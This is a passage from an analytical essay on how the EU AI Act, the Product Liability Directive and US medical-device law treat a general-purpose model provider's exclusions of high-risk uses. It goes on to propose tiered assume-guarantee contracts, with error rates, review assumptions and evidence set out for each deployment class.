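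Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other accompanying information. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion was not justified if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of misuse had to take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more of it.

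The conditions would have been hard to apply because Article 4c did not define how strong the reasons for expecting misuse had to be. The provider of a popular system nearly always has reason to expect someone will misuse it, so a strict regulator could have rejected almost every exclusion. A lenient regulator could have accepted one sentence in a manual as sufficient.

Gebru and colleagues expected the lenient result. They compared the exclusion to online privacy notices, which companies publish and few people understand. They also argued that it would pass all liability to integrators who lack the resources or access to examine a model, and that it would discourage developers from checking their own work. More than 50 institutions and individuals signed their brief, according to the AI Now Institute, where two of the lead authors worked.

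Their argument is strongest for faults that arise in training. If a model has memorised people's telephone numbers and medical documents, the company that chose the training data is best placed to deal with this, whatever its customers do. The argument is weaker for risks that depend on how the model is used, because integrators know more about that use. Gebru and colleagues accepted that integrators should answer for the specific context in which they apply a model.

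### What the final Act requires

The Act that the EU published in July 2024 contains neither of the Council's two articles. It keeps intended purpose as the test for systems and adds separate duties for model providers.

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A regulator can therefore compare an advertisement with the contract. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is always outside the intended purpose.

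Article 53 applies to the provider of a general-purpose model even if its terms exclude every high-risk use, though some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. The provider must give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system it can be integrated into, the acceptable use policy, the input and output formats, the technical means of integration and information about the training data.

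Annex XII doesn't require a provider to state an error rate for any task, or conditions that an integrator could check. A provider could therefore fill in every heading and still ask only for "appropriate human oversight". The duty to explain the model's limitations may require more, but Article 53 doesn't specify how much.

Integrators have to be more precise with their own customers. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must state the accuracy it has tested and that users can expect, the known circumstances that may affect it, and the measures for human oversight. These disclosures are much closer to an assume-guarantee contract. The maker of a recruitment product therefore owes employers figures that the model's provider does not clearly owe the maker.

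Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on another provider's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must normally give the new provider the necessary information, technical access and other assistance.

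An exclusion clause still has an effect under Article 25(2), as adopted in 2024. The original provider need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The paragraph lacks Article 4c's requirement of good faith and its exception for expected misuse. The critics of 2023 lost on this point but did better on models, because a disclaimer does not remove the duties in Article 53.

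The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). According to the European Parliament, the rules will now apply to recruitment and the other high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The chapter containing Article 53 has applied since August 2025. According to an independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

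### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) concerns systems with many purposes. The Commission deems such a system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk, if the provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its application or exclude those uses. These materials include instructions, contracts, terms of service, the usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation. The rule applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

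An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. The provider has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all its materials. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, by the law firm William Fry, concludes that contractual exclusions need "coherent operational substance". This goes somewhat further than paragraph 12, which concerns how the provider describes the system and does not expressly require the provider to block excluded requests. A filter that refuses to rank job applicants would still be good evidence that the provider takes its exclusion seriously.

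The draft creates a problem for providers that separate assured, unassured and forbidden uses. Suppose a company guarantees its assistant's summaries of business documents and permits every other lawful use without a guarantee. Because the company has presented the assistant as broadly applicable and excluded nothing, the assistant's intended purpose under paragraph 12 would include ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use. In the EU, the provider of a finished system therefore has to exclude high-risk uses consistently or meet the legal duties that come with them. A company that supplies only a model has more freedom, because the high-risk classification applies to systems.

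The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They may still matter a good deal in practice, since Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark. The Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) listed the Commission's latest steps in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The list included neither the final version nor the separate guidelines on Article 25, which the Commission had planned for 2026 and described in May as still in preparation.

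### The dispute over purpose and capability

BSA returned to the subject in September with *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), which argues that paragraph 12 turns a test of intended purpose into a test of capability. A general-purpose system can by nature do many things, and its provider cannot technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use, so BSA expects the draft to erase the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems.

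This overstates what the draft requires. BSA says a provider must prevent every high-risk use, whereas paragraph 12 refers to limiting or excluding such uses in the provider's materials. A company can describe its product consistently without controlling everything its customers do. Abel Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the forum that advises the Commission about the Act, reads the paragraph this way in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. He thinks the high-risk rules cover a provider that sells a product for every purpose but not one that genuinely limits high-risk uses.

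Dantas also argues that providers could enforce such limits, since they already train chatbots to refuse to help with bombs. Limits on hiring uses are harder to enforce, because a request to compare two CVs may come from a recruiter choosing between applicants or from one person choosing between two drafts of their own CV, and the text may not show which. This difficulty matters less than both sides suggest, because under paragraph 12, staying outside the high-risk rules does not require a perfect filter.

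BSA's objection to the use of foreseeability is stronger. Annex III repeatedly refers to systems "intended to be used" for a purpose. In 2022 the Council proposed replacing intended purpose with possible use, but the final Act does not include that change. Article 25 also refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until somebody changes their purpose, so lawmakers cannot have meant capability alone to determine whether a system is high-risk. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) adds in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that paragraph 12 makes it difficult to tell intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, two terms the Act defines separately.

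Other parts of the Act support the Commission's position. Article 75, as adopted in 2024, provides for authorities to check whether general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose meet the Act's requirements. A system is therefore not exempt merely because it is general. The definition of intended purpose also covers sales materials, so a company that advertises an assistant for "every task in your business" has made a claim that covers hiring, even if it doesn't mention hiring.

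Paragraph 12 is therefore sound where a provider advertises a system for everything. It is weakest where a provider describes its product neutrally, perhaps as "a writing assistant", and mentions no high-risk use. That provider has not said it intends the product for hiring, so the Commission would have to infer this from the lack of an exclusion. BSA asks the Commission to remove the language about feasible and foreseeable uses, but that would not help this provider much, because paragraph 12 already deems an unlimited general-purpose system high-risk before that language appears. A clearer remedy would be to state that foreseeability alone never makes a use intended.

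BSA also complains that, as it reads paragraphs 75 and 90 of the draft, a component with a narrow, low-risk task can lose its exemption when another company builds it into a larger high-risk system. The component's developer might then have a high-risk provider's duties because of a customer's decision. BSA has a good argument under Article 25, which places those duties on the company that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose.

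### Two assistants for personnel departments

A hypothetical company puts its own model behind a chat window and sells the assistant to personnel departments. Its website promises to "find your best candidates in minutes", and a ready-made prompt ranks ten CVs. But Clause 14 of its terms forbids customers from using the assistant for hiring decisions.

This company is the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer that uses the assistant as advertised is a deployer. The Commission's page about the *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. The company's website promotes that use, and only Clause 14 excludes it. The definition of intended purpose leads to this result even without paragraph 12.

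Article 6(3) exempts some preparatory tasks, but never when the system profiles people. Scoring applicants on their suitability for a job will normally count as profiling, so the company normally could not rely on this exemption for the ranking, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. It would also be unconvincing for the company to argue that an employer who breaks Clause 14 becomes the provider under Article 25, because an employer that uses the ready-made prompt has not changed the system's purpose.

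The company separately has the duties of a model provider under Article 53. If it sold only API access and a software firm used the model to build its own CV-ranking product, the firm would be the provider of the high-risk system because it put that system on the market under its own name. The company would owe the firm the documentation in Annex XII despite Clause 14. Article 25(4) would also require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

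Now imagine a competitor whose assistant drafts and summarises internal documents. Its brochure shows meeting minutes and travel policies, and its sales staff do not demonstrate anything to do with recruitment. The instructions, terms, brochure and technical documentation all contain the same text:

> Use this assistant to draft and summarise internal business documents. Do not use it to target job advertisements, filter applications, score or rank candidates, or inform decisions about promotion, dismissal, task allocation or an employee's performance. Do not use it to mark exams, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits.

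DIHK has asked the Commission for sample wording, a checklist and a self-assessment template. The text above is only an illustration, and a real provider would have to compare it with all eight areas in Annex III, which also include law enforcement and migration. The illustration's opening sentence is important because a short list of intended uses is easier to keep consistent than a long list of exclusions.

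On either side's reading, this assistant is not high-risk as sold. But an employer that pastes in 200 CVs and asks for a shortlist changes the intended purpose and can become the provider of a high-risk system. Data Protection Report gives two similar examples, an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose and one that creates an agent to sift CVs.

The employer would then need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system it did not develop. Data Protection Report warns that such documentation is harder to compile once development is complete. Because the exclusion is clear, Article 25(2) would not entitle the employer to the competitor's documentation. The employer could try to claim the information in Annex XII, but that is for companies that intend to integrate a model, and the employer has only used a finished product. In practice, it would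 probably have to stop using the system this way.

The rejected applicants would be in a worse position, because the employer might not know that it was responsible for the system. The competitor has no reason to tell the employer unless it notices the CVs. Article 4c would have required the competitor to act once it learned of the misuse, but the final Act has no equally direct rule for the provider of a general-purpose system that is not high-risk. The competitor would still be unwise to ignore the misuse, because if its staff began helping customers to rank applicants, its materials and statements would no longer be consistent, and it would be in much the same position as the company with Clause 14.

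### Liability to injured people

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, determines who must compensate a person injured by a defective product; the provider duties in the AI Act do not. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

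Suppose a manufacturer builds a language model into a home device that advises people with diabetes on insulin. The model confuses two units of measurement, and a patient who follows the advice falls seriously ill. She can claim compensation from the manufacturer, and also from the model's provider if the model was a defective component that made the device defective. The directive covers intangible components, so it should cover a model, though its application to general-purpose models is untested.

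Article 15 prevents either company from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the patient. She can claim from either of them even if the provider's terms forbid medical use and the manufacturer has agreed to bear every loss. The companies can divide the cost between themselves afterwards. The manufacturer can also agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software supplier.

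Deployment assumptions still matter, because a court considers a product's presentation and instructions when it decides whether the product is defective. A component maker also has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. If the provider had stated that separate software must check every dose against fixed limits, and the manufacturer left out that check, the provider could point to a specific fault in the device's design.

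Even a precise condition might not protect the provider. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Under the directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The objection to foreseeability in paragraph 12 does not apply here, because the directive expressly makes foreseeable use part of the test.

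Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A job applicant whom an assistant unfairly ranked last would have to rely on other laws, as would an insurance customer who lost money after receiving an incorrect notice that her policy had lapsed.

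### Intended use in US medical-device law

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis or treatment of disease, and the Food and Drug Administration infers this intention from the maker's conduct. Under the agency's intended-use regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, the evidence can include labels, advertisements, statements by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. If the hospital software firm from the earlier example advertised its summaries of patient records as a way to detect sepsis early, a footnote reading "not for diagnosis" would probably not help it. The agency amended the regulation in 2021 to clarify that a company's knowledge that doctors use an approved or cleared device in an unapproved way does not by itself show that the company intends that use.

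## Writing a separate contract for each class of deployment

Under all of these laws, a company's duties depend on the particular use, so a provider whose model ends up in both office assistants and recruitment software has good reason to describe the two uses separately. It can do the same with its guarantees. A *tiered contract* is a set of assume-guarantee contracts for one model, one for each deployment class. A retailer with a public chatbot then relies on the contract for chat, and the errors that the model makes as an agent no longer weaken that promise. (The access tiers that some providers sell are different, because they open capabilities to certain customers and may come without any guarantee.)

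### How one model can carry several contracts

Suppose a provider promises that summaries of documents under 50 pages will give every date correctly, and that summaries of English documents will name only people who appear in the original. Both promises cover a 20-page English report. Only the promise about dates covers a 20-page French report, and only the promise about names covers a 200-page English report. Neither promise covers a 200-page French report.

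Contract theorists call this combination the *conjunction* of two contracts. Incer and colleagues write it as

(A, G) ∧ (A′, G′) = (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′).

The union of the assumptions means that the combined contract covers any document that meets either set. The intersection of the guarantees seems to demand both promises for every document. In the canonical form, however, a guarantee counts as met automatically where its own assumptions fail, as *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* explains. For the short French report, G′ therefore allows any summary, and only the promise about dates has an effect. A provider that writes its guarantees without this exemption has to add it:

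(A ∪ A′, (G ∪ ¬A) ∩ (G′ ∪ ¬A′)),

where ¬A means everything outside A.

A model satisfies the conjunction exactly when it satisfies both contracts, so the provider can test each promise separately. The conjunction also refines each contract, so an integrator that already relies on one loses nothing when the provider adds another. The provider can therefore offer both the strong promise for trained office staff and the weaker one for everybody, rather than choosing between them.

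Merging, a different operation, intersects both the assumptions and the guarantees, giving (A ∩ A′, G ∩ G′). The merged contract would cover only the short English report, because nothing else meets both sets of assumptions. According to *Pacti* (2023), merging suits requirements that must hold at the same time, while conjunction suits those that need not. A provider can merge its contracts by accident if it lists all its conditions on one page and all its promises on the next, since a lawyer could argue that a customer must meet every condition before any promise applies. The provider should therefore write each promise next to the conditions it depends on.

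The formula treats a promise as either kept or broken, so error rates need extra care. A provider that promises an average of 1 error in 10,000 for English documents has not promised that rate for English legal contracts alone.

### Conditions for every deployment and conditions for one class

Engineers have attached several contracts to one component for a long time. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) represented each component by a set of contracts covering different aspects of it. Some conditions should apply to every customer, however, whatever else it wants from the component. Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Strong and Weak Contract Formalism for Third-Party Component Reuse*, therefore distinguish strong contracts from weak ones and write the whole set as

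⟨A, G, {⟨B₁, H₁⟩, …, ⟨Bₙ, Hₙ⟩}⟩.

A customer must meet the strong assumptions A to use the component at all, and then gets the strong guarantees G. Each weak guarantee H applies only if the customer also meets the matching weak assumptions B. For an aircraft's wheel brakes, for example, the strong assumption is that the two pedal signals agree, because the system's duplicate channels make no sense otherwise. A weak contract guarantees that the brakes respond within 10 milliseconds on a particular platform and compiler. A customer may choose another compiler, but then has no guarantee about the response time.

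The same team later applied the method to construction machinery in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. They developed software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader to a preset position and used it in two machines. A strong contract required each manufacturer to set a speed limit of no more than 20 km/h, above which the software switches itself off. A weak contract guaranteed that the arm would stop within 0.04 radians of the chosen position, provided that the angle sensor and the arm's controls were accurate enough.

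The larger loader did not meet the conditions for the accuracy guarantee, but it did not need that guarantee because it works slowly on closed sites, where an imprecise stop is not a safety problem. The smaller loader often works outside construction sites on tasks that require precision, so its designers used a better sensor and protected the stored position with an error-detecting code. Both machines could reuse the same software, but with different guarantees and different safety arguments. The team demonstrated the method on one component and did not measure whether it saves money or prevents accidents.

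A provider of a general-purpose model can divide its conditions in the same way. The strong assumptions might require the integrator to use a named model version, avoid forbidden uses and keep records. The weak assumptions would define the deployment classes. An integrator that breaks a strong assumption loses every guarantee, but one that fails to meet only the conditions for its class loses just that class's guarantee. Its use is then unassured unless it qualifies for another class.

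### Guarantees that change during operation

A deployment may meet its conditions during the day and fail them at night, when no reviewers are working. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, address this by having software check the conditions while the system runs. Schneider and Trapp (2011) showed how to specify these certificates and turn them into models for such checks. Each certificate contains several guarantees, and each guarantee has its own conditions, joined by "and" or "or". Some conditions are requirements on other components, while others are facts that nobody can establish until the system is in place, such as the temperature around it.

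Farm machinery illustrates the need for this. An implement can take control of the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, and farmers combine tractors, implements and sensors from different manufacturers in too many ways for anyone to analyse in advance. In *WAP*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) want safety experts or independent bodies to check the safety argument by hand before they issue a certificate. The software in the field then only has to determine which of the certificate's conditions are true.

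*Overture*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a robot that picks material out of bins while a person brings and collects the boxes. The robot has several speeds, each with its own guarantee. A faster arm takes longer to stop, so higher speeds require a longer time in which nobody can reach the robot. A laser scanner watches the surrounding area and guarantees that nobody can reach the robot for a certain time. Software compares the required time with the guaranteed time, first when engineers put the parts together and then repeatedly during operation. If a person comes closer, the robot slows down. In the guide's sample code, a missing measurement counts as a failed condition. A health and safety engineer must also approve the installation.

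The insurer from the earlier example could use this idea for its letters. Its software could count the letters each employee approves and hold the rest of the queue once somebody reaches 15 in an hour. Counting approvals would not show whether employees were paying attention, so the insurer would still need its quarterly test with planted errors. Schneider and colleagues also describe ConSerts as an early, partial version of a broader system for exchanging safety information.

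### Evidence for each situation

Unlike those methods, CUBICS, by Herd and colleagues (including the same Trapp), measures how much evidence supports each guarantee. An engineer divides the operating conditions into situations, such as a dry and windless night, and gives the component one contract for each. Each guarantee consists of an estimated probability of correct behaviour and a separate figure for uncertainty, which falls as results accumulate. If the system assigns an 80 per cent probability to being in one situation and 20 per cent to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's. CUBICS also calculates an overall guarantee that weights each situation by how often it occurs.

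Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations, each a combination of rain, wind and time of day, with failure rates they had chosen. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, with wider margins for rare situations. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions are true.

The next test used real driving images and the object detector that missed most people in fog. On rainy nights it found about 58 per cent of the people in view, compared with 65 per cent overall. Pooling all the results gave the same overall estimate as combining the separate situations, but the combined estimate had about 21 times as much uncertainty because some situations contained little data, which pooling had hidden.

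The images included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple tally would give a detection rate of zero. CUBICS estimated the rate at one in three, with two-thirds of the weight on uncertainty. That estimate comes entirely from the neutral starting value of 50 per cent, so nobody should quote it as a measured rate. It is useful for showing an engineer where to collect more data.

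The evaluation covered a single object-recognition component, not a language model. Also, a car's sensors can detect fog, but the text of a request rarely reveals the deployment class, so the provider depends on integrators to identify each product's class.

### Drawing the classes

A provider can sort deployments with four questions:

- How severe is the worst harm that one wrong output could cause?
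- Does a person intervene between the output and its effect?
- Who uses the output: trained staff, the public, or other software?
- Can anyone reverse the effect in time?

Three answers to each question would give 81 combinations. Many will have no customers, and the provider can merge others if the same assumptions and error rate suit them. It should split a class if error rates within it differ greatly in a small trial, or if a condition makes sense for only some of its members. An employee might review both a birthday message and a letter telling a patient to stop taking a drug, but a missed error in the letter could kill someone. The drafting contract below therefore excludes medical instructions.

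Giving each class an integrity level based on the severity of harm, as in functional safety standards, would be simpler but fits AI badly, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains. The standards prescribe development measures for each level, but engineers devised those measures for conventional software. The highest level also corresponds to a failure probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 each time the function has to act, whereas models for common classification tasks usually err between once in 10 and once in 1,000 attempts. A provider that assigned the highest level to a class might therefore set a target that no model could meet. Providers would do better to state the error rate that the model achieves in that class and let the integrator add safeguards.

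*Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022), a study of driverless vehicles in a factory, offers a simple pattern for wording a contract: if a condition is true, the component shall provide a property with a stated confidence. A supplier of pressure sensors could use the condition to record that its sensors perform less well in extreme cold. The integrator then judges whether the promised property is good enough for its system.

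A contract should require software that blocks payments rather than an instruction telling the model not to make them, because the software is more dependable. The machinery safety standard that Adler and Klaes discuss follows similar reasoning: it prefers removing a hazard to guarding against it, and a guard to a warning sign. Sometimes no component can make an assumption true. An infrared camera detects a worker only if the worker's clothing lets enough heat through, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear. Similarly, if the provider has tested a model only in English and German, the contract must limit the languages that customers use.

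### A contract table for four classes

The table uses the four classes from the earlier example. Its figures are illustrative and assume that the provider's tests support the earlier error rates. Every contract also includes the same strong assumptions: the integrator uses the named model version, stays within the published mix of tasks, avoids forbidden uses and keeps records for a year.

| Deployment class | Assumptions | Guarantee | Evidence | Who checks the assumptions |
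|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed drafting | A trained employee compares each text with its source before anyone relies on it. Reviewers catch at least 96 of 100 planted errors each quarter. No text gives medical or safety instructions. | At most 1 harmful error in 100,000 texts, counted after review | 30,000 drafts without a harmful error, and the reviewers' quarterly results | The integrator, each quarter |
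| Customer chat | The model answers from documents that the integrator has approved. It cannot change accounts or make payments. Every customer can reach an employee. | At most 1 harmful error in 10,000 answers, counted before the integrator's own filters | 30,000 answers without a harmful error, including replies to users who try to mislead the model | The integrator before launch, and the provider from a monthly sample |
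| Decisions about people | Applications are in a language and format that the provider tested. The employer supplies written criteria. A person makes each final decision. | At most 1 harmful error in 2,000 assessments, counted before human review | 6,000 assessments without a harmful error | An independent assessor, before launch and each year |
| Agents with write access | Separate software blocks any action that is not on a fixed list. An employee approves payments and permanent deletions. The integrator can restore all other data within an hour. | At most 1 harmful error in 500 tasks, counted before anyone restores data | 1,500 tasks without a harmful error | The integrator's security team, with a monthly restoration test |

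The provider also has to define what counts as a harmful error for each class. For chat, it could be a false answer that costs a customer money or makes them miss a deadline. For recruitment, it could be a score that wrongly puts an applicant on the shortlist, or keeps them off it, for a reason unrelated to the job criteria. If the contract doesn't define this, the two companies may agree on every record and still disagree about whether the guarantee failed.

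The provider specifies in each guarantee the point at which it counts errors, because an integrator could otherwise count the same safeguard twice. The drafting rate already includes the effect of the reviewers. The provider's 30,000 tests support a rate of 1 in 10,000 before review, and reviewers who catch nine errors out of ten reduce it to 1 in 100,000. An integrator that applied the reviewers' effect again would expect 1 in a million. Combining the test result with the reviewers' catch rate lets the provider run 270,000 fewer tests, but each result has up to a one in twenty chance of being misleading, so confidence in the combined rate may be as low as 90 per cent.

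Who should check a deployment depends on who would suffer from an error. An insurer that sends bad letters will eventually hear from its customers, so it has some reason to check its reviewers honestly. A rejected job applicant may never find out that a model misread their CV, and neither the employer nor the software firm loses much by it, so hiring deployments need an independent assessor. For agents, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes a stricter check, in which the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that each action respects the agreed limits before taking it.

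### Changes of class and new model versions

Suppose the retailer lets its chatbot pay refunds. The chat guarantee assumes that the model cannot make payments, so it ends when the new feature goes live. The agent contract applies only after the retailer has installed the software that blocks other actions, shown that it can restore its data and arranged for an employee to approve each refund. Paying refunds without that approval is an unassured use.

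The contract should require notice before a planned change, so that the provider and the integrator agree on the date one guarantee ends and another begins. It should also say what happens when a condition fails unexpectedly. If half the insurer's reviewers are ill, the product could hold the letters until they return, just as the robot slows down when a person comes near. The guarantee does not cover letters the product sends during that time.

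A new model version affects every class. In their work on wheel loaders, Sljivo and colleagues say engineers should reassess all of a component's contracts when the component changes. If they only add an assumption to a contract, they need to reassess only the contracts about the same kind of behaviour, such as timing. In the table, a new version means 67,500 new tests of the model, which would cost €337,500 at the earlier figure of €5 a test. The integrators also have to test their reviewers again, because a model that writes better may make errors that are harder to spot.

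The provider should keep the old version available until the new one has passed. If the new version passes in three classes but fails as an agent, customers with agents can stay on the old version while the others move. The provider should not count the old version's results toward the number required for the new one. CUBICS never discounts old results, so its confidence in a model may stay high after the model's performance has changed, which Herd and colleagues list as a weakness.

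### Human review in a recruitment product

Conjunction combines contracts for the same component. An integrator also has to combine the contracts of different components in its product, which theorists call *composition*. For example, a hypothetical firm sells software that assesses job applications, and it needs at most 1 harmful error in 20,000 assessments. The model's contract for decisions about people guarantees only 1 in 2,000, so the firm adds human review to reach the lower rate.

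If the model's error rate is p and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, the rate for the finished product is p(1 − c). With reviewers who catch 90 per cent, this is

1/2,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 1/20,000,

which meets the target with no margin. The table gives the result for other catch rates and for an employer with 60,000 applications a year, where the model alone would make up to 30 harmful errors.

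| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Harmful errors after review | Harmful errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 1 in 6,700 | 9 |
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 6 |
| 90% | 1 in 20,000 | 3 |
| 95% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 or 2 |

The model and its guarantee are the same in every row, so the result depends on the share of errors that reviewers are assumed to catch. Each percentage point below 90 raises the error rate by a tenth of the permitted maximum. If reviewers catch 70 per cent, the product makes three times as many harmful errors as the firm can accept, even though the provider has kept its promise. The provider's table requires a person to make each final decision, but not to catch any particular share of errors. The firm has to add a minimum share itself and pass that condition on to the employers who do the reviewing.

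The firm can test the condition with planted errors, as the insurer does. A team whose true catch rate is exactly 90 per cent would usually fail the insurer's test, so the firm needs either better reviewers than the calculation suggests or a larger test. A team with a true rate of 97 per cent would pass about four times in five.

The planted errors must include applicants whom the model wrongly rejected. Recruiters often want this software so that they can read only the shortlist, which means they never see those applicants. Suppose half the model's harmful errors are wrongful rejections, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the errors on the shortlist. They then catch only 47.5 per cent of all harmful errors, and the product makes about 1 harmful error in 3,800 assessments. A test that used only shortlisted applicants would miss the wrongful rejections. To reach the target, people would have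 to review rejections as carefully as the shortlist, which removes much of the saving that employers wanted from the software.

### Products that span several classes

Many customers do not fit into one class. The insurer may use the model both to draft letters and to answer questions on its website. The provider can largely avoid this problem by assigning classes to products rather than customers, so that the insurer uses the drafting contract for its letters and the chat contract for its website.

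A single product that does several jobs is harder. Suppose an office assistant drafts texts in nine requests out of ten and changes records in the tenth. If it meets the conditions of both contracts, the promised rates give

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/500 ≈ 1/4,800,

and changes to records cause about 96 per cent of the harmful errors. Unlike the earlier average across all of a provider's customers, this one uses only the integrator's own requests, so it is a fair estimate for the product as long as the integrator keeps measuring the mix. The weighted guarantee in CUBICS works the same way.

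The calculation requires the integrator to tell the two kinds of request apart. Software can identify changes to records, because the model has to call a tool to make them, but it cannot easily distinguish texts an employee has checked from those forwarded unread. If some employees skip the check, the integrator can claim the drafting guarantee only for texts whose review it can document.

### Misdeclared classes

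An integrator might also choose the wrong class on purpose. The recruitment firm could call its product "reviewed drafting", because a recruiter glances at every ranking, and advertise a rate of 1 in 100,000. The guarantee would not apply, because the firm's actual deployment does not meet the assumptions. But customers might believe the advertisement, and the provider's good defence would not help the rejected applicants.

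False declarations also distort the provider's evidence. Herd and colleagues simulated this by moving up to half of the detector's clear-day results into the records for snowy nights and foggy dawns, which made the estimates for bad weather too optimistic. Foggy dawns had little real data, so even a few misplaced results visibly changed the estimate. A provider that collects results from its customers could similarly come to believe that its model is good at recruitment because results from some drafting products were counted in that class.

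A provider can detect some false declarations. Its records show whether a supposed drafting product calls tools that change files, and a customer sending several hundred CVs a day would give it reason to ask questions. The provider cannot see what the reviewers do, or what happens to the model's output after it leaves the API. For decisions about people, the independent assessor must check these things on site. The objection remains strong for cheap products with small customers, who are unlikely to pay for such a visit.

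### How many classes a provider can test

Every class needs its own evidence, so a detailed scheme soon becomes too expensive. A provider that promised at most 1 error in 10,000 for each of the 81 combinations above would need about 2.4 million tests, costing roughly €12 million, for every model version. Herd and colleagues face the same problem, because each new condition multiplies the number of situations and leaves many with hardly any data. They suggest arranging the situations in a hierarchy but have not yet tried it.

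According to Schneider and colleagues, it is not unusual for an automotive company to assure more than a thousand versions of a powertrain control system in a year. Its engineers know what differs between two versions and can often work out which parts of the old analysis still apply. A provider cannot reason this way about a language model, since nobody can yet derive the model's error rate in recruitment from its error rate in chat. The provider should therefore start with a few broad classes and add another only when enough customers need a promise that the existing contracts do not include.

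Broad classes also have a drawback for an integrator whose product is easier for the model than the rest of its class, because the contract promises less than the model could deliver on that product. The integrator can run more tests on its own product, or ask the provider to split the class and share the cost.

### Unassured classes and uses that fit none

A provider may be tempted to guarantee only the easy classes of deployment and not the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, a provider that guaranteed only drafting and chat could truthfully advertise that its guarantees cover three-quarters of its customers' use, but about 90 per cent of the harmful errors would fall outside them. Agents and decisions about people caused 275 of the 305 harmful errors in every million tasks.

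Leaving a class unassured is better than promising an error rate without evidence, but the provider should publish the share of tasks and the estimated share of harmful errors that fall in its unassured classes, so that customers can see what the guarantees leave out. For an unassured class, the provider can also make promises that don't require an error rate, such as keeping a version available for a year, giving notice before withdrawing it, and telling integrators about the failures it has found in that class. Integrators can check whether the provider has kept to the dates and use the list of failures to design their own tests.

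Some uses will fit none of the classes. A company might build a reading tutor for seven-year-olds, who are neither trained staff nor ordinary customers and cannot judge whether an answer is wrong. The overall guarantee in CUBICS does not account for situations that nobody has defined, and a set of deployment classes has the same gap. The contract should state that a use outside every class has no guarantee, even if it resembles one of them. Otherwise the company could use tests with adults to claim the chat guarantee for its tutor.

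Under this rule, new uses, which people understand least, start without a guarantee. The provider can shorten that period by asking integrators to report uses that do not fit any existing class and reviewing the reports at each release. If 40 companies are building reading tutors, they can share the cost of a fifth class. If only one company is building them, it will probably have to test the model itself.

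## What tiered access programmes promise today

Several providers offer one model to different customers on different terms. Most of these schemes are only access tiers, although they resemble tiered contracts. An integrator can tell the difference by asking which deployments a scheme covers, what the provider assumes about them, what the provider guarantees, what evidence supports the guarantee, and what happens if the guarantee fails.

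### Six existing schemes

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is voluntary guidance for providers from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. On the guidance's website, a provider picks one of three types of model, from narrow tools to the most capable general-purpose models, and one of four types of release, such as public weights or access through an API. The provider then receives a list of practices for that combination. The lists are longer for more capable models and wider releases.

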